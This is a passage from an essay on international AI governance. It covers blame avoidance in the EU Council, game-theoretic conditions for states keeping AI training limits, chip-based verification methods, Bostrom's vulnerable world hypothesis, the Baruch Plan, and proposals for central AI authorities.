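The best evidence that governments hide their opposition for this reason comes from the Council of the European Union. About 80 per cent of the measures that it could have adopted by majority passed without recorded opposition. Between 2006 and 2008, Novak held forty-five interviews with people involved in the Council's work to find out why (*The Opacity of Consensus*, 2011). They told her that the government holding the presidency wanted to pass as many laws as possible, and stopped negotiating soon after it had a large enough majority. Participants worked out in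 their heads whether enough states opposed a measure to block it, and the presidency then declared that it had the majority without anyone calling a formal vote.

Ministers who had lost usually kept quiet about it. Novak (2013), in *The Silence of Ministers*, explains that they expected voters to blame them for failing to defend the national interest. A recorded "no" also made the law harder to pass at home, and it could annoy the presidency and the European Commission, which would weaken the minister's position in the next negotiation. Some governments told their delegations not to publicise defeats.

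In *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union*, Novak (2014) names Denmark, Germany and Britain as exceptions that sometimes registered opposition, for instance as a signal to lobbies at home. Some ministers told the public they had voted against a law they had supported.

More openness did not solve the problem. The Council has published votes since 1993, but only for measures it adopted, so the public record doesn't show who blocked the others. Novak argues that publication even discouraged ministers from voting against laws that would pass anyway. When the Council opened some sessions to the public, negotiators moved the bargaining to the lunch break.

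Novak relied on insiders' accounts of a single institution, and the ministers she studied were hiding defeats. Where every member has a veto, a country that objects wins, so its minister has no defeat to hide and can say at home that the country stood firm. The fear of blame that kept Novak's ministers quiet could make a minister more willing to block an AI agreement if voters at home see a concession as weakness.

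### Blaming Brussels

Novak's interviews also support an objection to the whole argument. Ministers sometimes blamed "Brussels" for unpopular decisions that they did not really oppose. Journalists at Investigate Europe made the same complaint in openDemocracy, arguing that politicians who blame the EU are blaming themselves, because their own ministers sit in its main lawmaking body. If governments routinely use international bodies as scapegoats, these bodies seem to get too much blame, not too little.

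Voters do blame the EU, but they have no European government to vote out. Sara Hobolt and James Tilley, in *Blaming Europe?* (2014), used surveys from all twenty-seven countries then in the EU, along with experiments, to study how people divide responsibility between the EU and their own government. Supporters of the EU tended to credit it when things went well, and opponents tended to blame it when things went badly. Voters who held the EU responsible for poor results came to trust it less as a whole.

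*Multilevel Blame Games* (2020), by Tim Heinkelmann-Wild and Bernhard Zangl, examined whom politicians blamed in public during disputes over EU migration policy. Governments sometimes blamed the EU's institutions, but they also blamed one another or spread the blame widely. Their choice depended partly on who had made the policy and who was carrying it out, since an accusation has to be plausible. This suggests that a forum with few powers of its own, such as an AI forum that can only host negotiations, is hard to blame convincingly, at least to people who know how it works.

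An international body can become a very unpopular scapegoat without anyone being able to hold the governments that run it accountable. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. The body's officials may lose money or standing while the ministers who blocked a decision keep their jobs. If governments respond by cutting the body's budget, it will be even less able to act next time.

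Blame without sanctions can still have some effect. After the inquiries into Rwanda and the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia, the UN revised its peacekeeping practices and created the post of special adviser on preventing genocide. In 2005 the member states endorsed a "responsibility to protect" people from mass atrocities. Erskine treats such changes as evidence that an organisation can learn from a moral failure. But in 2009 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, said many of the institutional recommendations had still not been fully carried out. The 2005 text also left any use of force to the Security Council, as Erskine points out, so the permanent members kept their veto.

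### Who would answer for a missing AI agreement

If governments failed to agree on any limit for advanced AI and a system later caused a disaster, people would probably first blame the company that built it. They might then ask why the company's home government had allowed the system, and only after that why there was no treaty.

One reason is that people tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an omission with the same result. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron showed this in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In one of their stories, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Many of the students thought the recommendation was worse, although the player had the same intention in both versions. The students were judging individuals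 in invented situations, so their answers are only a rough guide to how the public would judge a government.

People attract more blame for failing to act when they had a duty to act. The Security Council has the main responsibility for international peace, so Carlsson's inquiry on Rwanda could judge its conduct against that responsibility. No international body has a comparable duty to prevent harm from advanced AI. It is also harder to show what an AI agreement would have achieved. The inquiry could assess what 2,500 soldiers should have been able to do, but if governments never wrote a treaty, nobody can examine its terms to judge whether they would have prevented a disaster.

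Grant and Keohane list seven ways to hold powerful actors accountable in world politics. Most of them work better against a company than against a forum where talks have failed.

| Mechanism | After AI talks fail | After a company's system causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Governments can dismiss envoys, who were probably following instructions | The board can dismiss the chief executive |
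| Supervisory | The forum answers to its member states, which are the ones that disagreed | Regulators can investigate |
| Fiscal | Members can cut the forum's budget, which mainly hurts its staff | Funders can withhold money |
| Legal | Courts have little to enforce, because states have no general duty to agree | Victims can sue |
| Market | The forum has no customers or shareholders | Customers and investors can leave |
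| Peer | Other governments can isolate an objector | Other companies can refuse to work with it |
| Reputational | Journalists and campaigners can name the objectors | Journalists and campaigners can name the company |

Only peer pressure and reputation directly affect a government that blocked the talks. The leading AI states are easy to identify. In November 2026, for example, Russia and the United States faced public criticism by name over the talks on autonomous weapons. But the most powerful states are the hardest to isolate, and criticism from abroad may not matter much to their voters. Companies are easier to punish, but blaming a company for an accident puts no direct pressure on the governments that failed to agree.

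Both companies and states can also say that if they did not build the most capable systems, a rival would. Thompson rejects this excuse because every competitor could use it. He has a more useful answer to the related claim that competition leaves them no choice. He argues that when officials have only bad options, critics should work out which options were available and judge the officials by how they chose among those. A government may have good reason not to stop AI development alone, but that doesn't excuse it for refusing a joint limit that its rivals were ready to accept, if it could have checked that they were complying.

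To find out who was responsible for inaction, someone would have to investigate what each government offered and refused. Official inquiries often avoid assigning responsibility. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report, but chose not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have split the commission apart. Thompson thinks the omission made the report a poorer guide for later officials. An inquiry into failed AI talks would face even more pressure to avoid blame if its members came from the governments concerned.

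Thompson suggests appointing overseers to watch how an organisation works and recommend changes before it fails. If they neglect this task, everyone knows whom to blame. In AI talks, overseers could report which governments had objected to which clauses and whether the forum's rules were causing the delay. They would need to be independent and well informed, but Thompson warns that these requirements conflict because people usually learn how an organisation works from the inside. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it or the governments that oversee those companies. In a forum that decides by consensus, the governments most likely to be named in the reports could block the overseers' appointment.

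## The case that states can cooperate without a central authority

A government that breaks an international agreement may have little to fear from voters, judges or foreign critics, but it still needs the other parties to comply. In the 1980s a group of American political scientists argued that the threat of losing their cooperation can often replace an enforcer. Scholars usually call this group institutionalists, because they also thought that international institutions make the threat more reliable. They accepted that states live in anarchy, with no authority above them, but denied that cooperation must therefore be rare.

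### Retaliation in place of enforcement

Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states agree to limit the AI systems they train. In each round, each state either keeps to the limit or cheats. Each cell below shows state A's payoff first, then state B's.

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, each does better by cheating, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and get 1, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

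Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes two computer tournaments in which programs played a game with these payoffs repeatedly against the same opponents. A very simple program called Tit for Tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Permanent retaliation is harsher: each state keeps the limit until it catches the other cheating, and then cheats for ever. As before, δ is the weight a state gives the next round, known as its discount factor. A state that always keeps the limit gets 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good if

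δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The agreement does not need a central authority to enforce it if both states value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

Tit for Tat requires more patience than permanent retaliation. A state facing it could alternate between cheating and keeping the limit, getting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and Tit for Tat deters this only if δ is at least 2/3. But it lets the two states resume cooperation after a breach, whereas under permanent retaliation one mistake ends cooperation for good. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach in one round out of twenty, an agreement between two honest states under permanent retaliation would last only twenty rounds on average. The states might also doubt that anyone would retaliate for ever, because both would gain by starting again.

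### Late detection and large prizes

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) listed three conditions that affect how likely states are to cooperate: the payoffs, how much the future matters to the states, and the number of players. He also warned that reciprocity loses its effectiveness if states cannot reliably tell when others are cheating.

If cheating goes undetected for three rounds, the cheater gets 5 three times before the payoff falls to 1, and the condition for cooperation becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.79. If the other side instead has a chance p of discovering the cheating in each round, the threshold for δ is 1/(1 + p), so a one-in-four chance of discovery raises it from 0.5 to 0.8.

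The size of the gain from cheating matters even more. Suppose cheating once on an AI limit yields 50 instead of 5, because it gives the cheater a decisive lead. Even if the other state finds out after one round, the threshold is (50 − 3)/(50 − 1), or about 0.96.

| What cheating brings | When the other state finds out | Lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a round | after one round | 0.50 |
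| 5 a round | after three rounds | 0.79 |
| 5 a round | one chance in four each round | 0.80 |
| 50, once | after one round | 0.96 |
| a lead that makes retaliation impossible | at any time | none is high enough |

In the last case the cheater keeps getting 5 or more in every round, because the other state can no longer respond. Oye pointed out that the reasoning about repeated games assumes one round does not change the options in later ones. A surprise attack that destroys the enemy's forces breaks this assumption.

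How well the institutionalist case applies to advanced AI therefore depends partly on how long a lead would last. If rivals can copy new methods within months, cheating gives only a temporary advantage, and the lower thresholds are reasonable estimates. If AI systems can speed up AI research so much that a small lead keeps growing, the higher thresholds are more accurate, and retaliation may come too late to matter.

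One remedy is to divide an agreement into small steps. In Oye's example, parties exchanging thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil are less tempted to cheat if they split the deal into a series of payments and deliveries. States could similarly begin with a loose limit on AI development and tighten it a little each year. If each step put only a tenth of the prize of 50 at stake, the threshold would return to 0.5. But this would not help if one hidden training run could produce the decisive system, because the prize could not be divided.

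### Information, reputation and linked issues

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane used the same logic to explain why states set up international regimes, the shared rules and organisations that cover a subject such as trade or money. A regime can work without commanding its members. It can define what counts as cheating and collect information about members' conduct, so that they notice cheating sooner. Regular meetings let a state build a reputation that affects how others deal with it later.

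A regime also links separate issues, so a state that cheats on one can lose something on another. In the game above, if a cheater also lost trade worth 1 a round, its payoff after discovery would fall from 1 to 0 and the threshold would drop from 0.5 to 0.4. If the prize for cheating were 50, the threshold would fall only from 0.96 to 0.94. Ordinary trade penalties would therefore do little to deter a state that expected a decisive lead.

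Retaliation is harder to use in large groups. Oye imagined a prisoner's dilemma with twenty prisoners instead of two. If one confesses and the others retaliate by confessing, they all suffer, including those who had kept silent. A regime can help by letting members punish only the offender. In the Cold War, for example, the United States and its allies kept a common list of goods and technology that they would not sell to the Soviet Union. They could see from the list which exports broke the agreement, so they did not retaliate over exports that were allowed.

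For AI, this would mean defining precisely which training runs are forbidden. If the rule only banned "dangerous" systems, each side could deny breaking it, and the others could not be sure when to retaliate.

### When states compare their gains

The best-known objection came from Joseph Grieco in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that the institutionalists had misunderstood realists such as Waltz, who thought cooperation was difficult not only because states might cheat but also because a rival might gain more from it.

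The objection changes the payoffs. Suppose a state subtracts from its payoff twice the amount by which its rival does better. A deal that gives it 3 and the rival 4 is then worth 1, the same as no cooperation, so the state has no reason to accept it, however patient it is. An equal deal can also become harder to sustain. If each state adds to its payoff the amount by which it does better than the other, successful cheating is worth 10 instead of 5, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

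Fearon (1998) replied in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a concern for relative gains blocks cooperation only when a state expects the other to turn its gains into future threats or extortion, and the two cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. Fearon found little sign of such fears in the talks on trade barriers between the United States and the European Community that Grieco had used as evidence. Negotiators bargained hard, but a government may want a larger share for its own industries without fearing that its partner will use the rest to coerce it.

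This answer works well for trade between allies but less well for AI. Military planners in Washington and Beijing worry about what the other side could do with a more capable system, and nobody can reliably measure each side's gains, let alone divide them to keep the balance. Fearon also accepted that Tit for Tat may fail when an agreement changes the states' future power, because the weaker state can no longer retaliate effectively. Grieco's objection therefore applies more strongly to limits on advanced AI than to the cases he studied.

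### A long future and hard bargaining

Fearon also objected that the prisoner's dilemma offers only one way to cooperate, while real states must first choose among many possible agreements. In his model, states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then play a repeated game to enforce it. A state that cares a lot about the future is more likely to keep a deal, but it also has more reason to hold out for a better one, because it gives more weight to the years it will spend under the agreement.

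In his simplest model there are two possible deals. State 1 values them at x and y, with x the larger, and state 2 values them at 1 − x and 1 − y. Each state waits for the other to give in. While they wait, they pay costs of c₁ and c₂ a year for having no agreement, and they discount the future at a rate r a year. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

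Suppose x = 1, y = 0, the discount rate is 10 per cent and each state loses 5 a year while there is no agreement. The expected delay is then one year. If the states are more patient and discount at 5 per cent, the delay is two years. If they discount at 10 per cent but lose only 1 a year, it is five years. Governments that have not yet suffered much from the lack of an AI agreement might therefore hold out for a long time, even if all of them would prefer either deal to none.

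Whether a long future causes a stalemate depends on the bargaining model. If states know each other's positions and can offer any compromise between the two deals, standard bargaining theory predicts an immediate agreement. If they are unsure of each other's limits, the theory allows both quick and slow outcomes.

The early Cold War fits this account quite well. Before satellites, neither superpower could check a broad arms agreement without inspectors, and the Soviet Union would not let them in. Nikita Khrushchev compared an inspector who promised not to spy with a mouse that promised to leave the cheese alone. The two sides reached a limited ban on nuclear tests in 1963, partly because each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to bargain over missile defences and new missiles, and in 1972 they signed the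 first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The main difficulty in those talks was agreeing which side would make concessions on which weapons, rather than whether anyone would cheat.

Better monitoring would not necessarily have produced an agreement sooner. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He thought waiting would bring better terms. A government that believes its lead in AI is growing has the same reason to wait.

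Fearon also thought regimes could make bargaining easier in some ways. In the trade talks that ended in 1967, delay increased the political damage to any government that seemed to be causing the failure, and the negotiators settled only when the American president's authority to make a deal was about to expire. This qualifies the claim that no government suffers when an international body deadlocks. Governments can be hurt by putting a regime they already value at risk, but there is no AI regime of comparable value.

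### What good compliance proves

States generally keep their treaties, and some scholars took this as evidence that enforcement hardly matters. They argued that most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or trained staff, or changed circumstances, and that the parties should respond with help and discussion rather than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suspected that states were mostly signing treaties that required little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes despite losing most of its rehearsals, because it now chooses easier pieces. A fair test has to account for what they called the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

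In their model of a trade agreement, deeper tariff cuts make cheating more tempting and so require longer punishments. Without a treaty, two states would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent. To support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, they need only threaten to suspend it for two rounds after a breach. But even a threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, although the states are patient, with a discount factor of 0.95.

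Several arms agreements look shallow by this measure. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second SALT treaty would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Trade agreements did become deeper, and states also strengthened their enforcement. The old trade system authorised sanctions only once, because the accused state could block them, and the World Trade Organization ended its ability to do so.

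Downs and colleagues acknowledged that some cases fit their argument less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. They argued that these agreements followed a transformation of Soviet politics, so nobody can say what the two sides would have done without the treaties. That is fair for the 1991 treaty but less convincing for the 1987 one, which the superpowers signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

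This criticism does not show that states need a central authority. Downs and colleagues thought the most effective enforcement was probably decentralised, with states punishing breaches themselves. Their argument weakens the case for optimism based on compliance figures, but leaves Axelrod's and Keohane's reasoning about retaliation largely intact. States' good record of complying with existing treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would comply with a demanding AI agreement. They may keep a promise to share research without any threat of punishment, but a cap well below what companies plan to build would need quick detection of breaches and a serious response.

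### What inspectors of an AI limit would look for

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how governments could check on one another even if a well-funded state was trying to deceive them. They described three tasks that inspectors would have: knowing where specialised AI chips are, checking that nobody is using the known chips for a forbidden training run, and making sure that a system submitted for testing is the one its developer uses.

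They recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and then check that it stays where its owner says it is. Secret data centres are harder to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Spreading runs this way also makes it harder to exempt small data centres, since several groups of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together.

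Inspectors who know where a chip is may still not know what it is being used for. A data centre could keep a record of its work, and inspectors could repeat part of that work to check that the result matches. But they would need to do this at a site that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. They could also look for outside signs of training, such as power use, but an operator could probably disguise these.

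Limiting the connections between chips is more promising. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to exchange data freely with one another but restrict the flow to and from the rest of the data centre. These chips could still run a trained model and send text to users, but they could not exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to take part efficiently in a big training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the code, which matters because China objects to inspections that would expose its models' weights, as Chatham House reported in 2026.

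The most ambitious proposal is to build the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could confirm what the chip had been used for or block forbidden work, and an enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

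Getting rival states to trust the device could take longer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they could design it together and justify every choice, so that neither could easily hide a weakness. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. Both sides would also want inspectors in the factories, random tests of finished devices, and a register of chips and data centres. Older chips without the processor would need separate supervision, because otherwise a state could collect enough of them to train a system in secret.

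| Method | Readiness | Main effect on a would-be cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | available now, if governments grant access | earlier discovery |
| Chips that report their location | needs better protection against tampering | earlier discovery of diverted chips |
| Repeating a sample of recorded work | needs a data centre that both sides trust | higher chance of discovery |
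| Limits on connections between chips | needs small changes to existing technology | makes large training runs inefficient |
| Secure processors on chips | early versions possible within about two years; international trust may take longer | higher chance of discovery, or no opportunity to cheat |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | established practice in other fields | higher chance of discovery |

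The readiness ratings mostly follow Scher and Thiergart, who found that the great majority of the methods they examined needed years of further research. But they thought governments could check compliance with many agreements quite soon if they allowed more physical access to make up for the missing technology. The obstacle is therefore as much political as technical.

### How checking changes the incentives

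Fearon's own condition for a stable agreement includes the delay before cheating is discovered. With the payoffs used here, now counted per year, an agreement holds if the yearly discount rate multiplied by the delay in years is no more than about 0.69. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the parties could tolerate a delay of almost seven years. If cheating brings 50 a year instead of 5, the limit falls to about 0.042 and the longest tolerable delay to five months.

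Inspections twice a year might then be too rare, while inspections every three months would be enough if they never missed anything. If a government discounted the future at 30 per cent a year, perhaps because it expected AI to transform the balance of power soon, the longest tolerable delay would fall to about seven weeks.

Early discovery can also reduce what a state gains by cheating. If a forbidden training run takes six months and inspectors find it after three, the other states can respond before the system exists. The cheater may have some experience by then, but not the decisive lead. Limits on connections between chips slow a run, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

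Random testing is better at catching large violations than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one in a thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, those checks would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 devices the chance would be under 10 per cent, and with a single device 0.1 per cent. These odds may be acceptable for enforcing a limit on big training runs, which require many chips. But random testing gives little protection against theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough, so other defences would have to catch that.

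Detection also has to lead to a response. According to research cited by Downs and colleagues, the United States missed most of Japan's violations of a treaty limiting naval forces between the world wars, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected. The parties to an AI agreement would do well to settle in advance what would count as evidence of a breach and how each would respond. Otherwise a state could reasonably expect to finish a prohibited system while its rivals argued about the evidence.

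### The difficulty of starting

The repeated game explains why states might keep an agreement they already have, but it explains much less about how they reach one. If both states are cheating, neither gains by stopping alone, however patient they are, so permanent non-cooperation is as stable as cooperation.

With the original payoffs, a state that went first would lose 1 in a single round. If the other state then joined in, the first state would gain 2 in every later round, which is worth 18 today at a discount factor of 0.9. Going first would therefore be worthwhile if the other state had even a 6 per cent chance of following. But if one round of unilateral restraint let the rival take a decisive lead, and the first state lost 50 as a result, going first would not be worthwhile even if the other state was certain to follow. The large prize that tempts states to cheat on an AI agreement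 therefore also makes it dangerous to go first.

The states would therefore have to start together, with a way to check compliance already in place. But they need some agreement to build it, because inspectors must enter factories and rivals must accept a common hardware design. Aarne and Petrie expect that this would eventually require an international body. That body need not be a world government, but one reluctant state could block its creation in a forum that works by consensus.

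The institutionalists acknowledged that regimes are hard to set up. Oye wrote that creating and running one can itself demand "an extraordinary degree of cooperation", which limits where regimes will work. Keohane traced the economic regimes he studied to the years after the Second World War, when the United States was strong enough to lead in establishing them. That allowed him to argue that they might outlast its dominance. No state is in a comparable position to persuade both its allies and its main rival to cooperate on AI.

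*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews forty-three works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be and believe that restraint would benefit them all.

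## The case for and against a central authority over AI

Retaliation cannot deter a state from breaking an agreement if the state expects a successful breach to put it beyond its rivals' reach. Some writers conclude that the most dangerous technologies need a central authority, a body that can decide for all states and enforce its decisions. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known version of this argument. The United States officially proposed such a body for atomic energy in 1946.

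### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks the world was lucky with nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so, and punishment would not have deterred them all.

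His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

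- States cannot police their territory well enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

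Only the lack of global coordination resembles what international relations scholars call anarchy, and Bostrom treats even that as a matter of degree.

Cheap nuclear weapons would be disastrous because a few people want destruction, but other technologies could be disastrous even if nobody did. If a nuclear power could safely destroy its rival by striking first, each side would have a reason to attack early for fear that the other would. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent machines in the same category. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

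Better policing at home would not solve this, because the states themselves have the incentive to act dangerously. Bostrom says the solution becomes "trivial" with effective global governance, which could prohibit the dangerous use and inspect everyone. He uses "effective" to mean able to secure cooperation even from states with strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to join it. A world organisation that decided by consensus would not be able to do that, however many members it had.

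He also doubts that governments can wait until a danger is obvious. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments might have much less time to respond to a new technology.

Bostrom has serious reservations about the remedy. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. A world government would also be further removed from the people it ruled, so they might see it as less legitimate, and it could drift from the public interest. He regards his hypothesis as an open question and does not judge whether the benefits of global governance outweigh the dangers. His argument supports only the power to handle the gravest problems, such as war between great powers and races to develop catastrophic technologies.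 One superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would also satisfy the hypothesis.

### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. Their advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection would not be enough. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these plants among countries so that no state would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

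President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the proposed authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he added penalties. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment, so he asked for an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

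Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

On 31 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that this was not enough, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Baruch therefore needed the Soviet Union to agree to limit its own veto. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, says the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

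It would probably have failed even without the dispute over the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that several obstacles were each serious enough to sink it:

- Neither leader was likely to give up the bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned it, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his weapons too.
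- The stages favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources first, and the Americans could then have walked away having given up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".
- Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Moscow a threat to its survival.
- Many American officials saw no urgency, because they expected their monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

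Some Americans thought at the time that the veto was the wrong issue for Baruch to fight over. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war, even if the violator vetoed action by the Security Council. By the same reasoning, abolishing the veto would not have given the UN any means short of war to punish a great power.

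Later writers draw different lessons for AI from the plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues instead argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Their explanation fits the history better, because the order of the plan's stages would have left the Soviet Union worse off even if it had not cared about sovereignty. They warn that rivals will consider an AI proposal unfair if it locks in one country's lead.

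One failed negotiation is weak evidence about AI, and some circumstances are more favorable to agreement now than in 1946 while others are less so. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know more about each other and have less incompatible economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union did. But in 1946 a single government held nuclear technology, its commercial value was uncertain, and everyone had seen what it did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Today private companies lead in AI, the technology is already worth a great deal to them, and its worst risks are harder to picture.

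### Who would decide in current proposals

According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of an authority that owns the dangerous technology in 2024, arguing that new technologies may demand solutions on that scale. Advocates of such bodies have generally written more about what the bodies would control than about how they would vote, so readers have to infer the likely effect of a disagreement between the United States and China from each design.

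Under the most centralised design, the Multinational AGI Consortium proposed in 2023, member states would jointly oversee a single international laboratory and prohibit anyone else from developing the most advanced AI. Whatever the voting rule, the United States and China would each have to enforce the prohibition on their own companies. If the laboratory's board outvoted either government on a question that government considered vital, it could let its companies resume work and end the laboratory's monopoly.

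Haydn Belfield's 2025 blueprint keeps AI development at the national level. An international agency would evaluate AI models and accredit each country's regulator, and countries would have to accept strict oversight to get the best chips. Accreditation would be the important decision. If the agency refused to accredit China's regulator, China could lose access to the chips, but it would keep its existing data centres and have more reason to make its own chips. The agency would find it much harder to refuse the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

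Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", would create a club of states rather than a world authority. As Hatz summarises it, members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states outside. The club would not need a worldwide vote. If China disagreed with the terms, it could stay out, but it would then have no say and the members would try to keep chips from it. The club could hardly work without the United States. Hatz also notes the criticism, which the nuclear regime has faced too, that such clubs can deepen the division between states that have a technology and those that do not.

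Some advocates would let a minority of members order a halt. Suppose any six members of a twenty-member body could switch off a data centre through controls built into its chips. China could then stop an American project if five other members agreed. Disagreement would tend to halt development, whereas under consensus it tends to preserve the status quo and let development continue. But a government that expected its rivals to use this power against it would have a strong reason not to join, or to keep some chips outside the system.

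### One body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is the standard comparison of central and scattered governance. It draws on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements, and discusses six considerations.

| Consideration | In favour of one body | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | It can influence states and other organisations | Capturing one body gives a lobby less control |
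| Cost | Small states and campaigners have fewer meetings to attend | None that they identify |
| Speed and resilience | It can plan ahead for new technology | Small groups can act sooner, and one failure does less damage |
| Membership and strictness | One set of rules can cover everyone, if everyone joins | Powerful states may accept narrow agreements when they would reject a broad one |
| Choice of forum | States cannot easily move a subject to a weaker body | Supporters of a rule can leave a forum that is blocked |
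| Coordination | It is less likely to issue conflicting rules | Organisations can experiment and adjust to one another |

Separate institutions can work against each other for a long time. The 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to correct this. On the other hand, negotiations with many parties are slow. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took ninety-one months to agree to a cut of 38 per cent.

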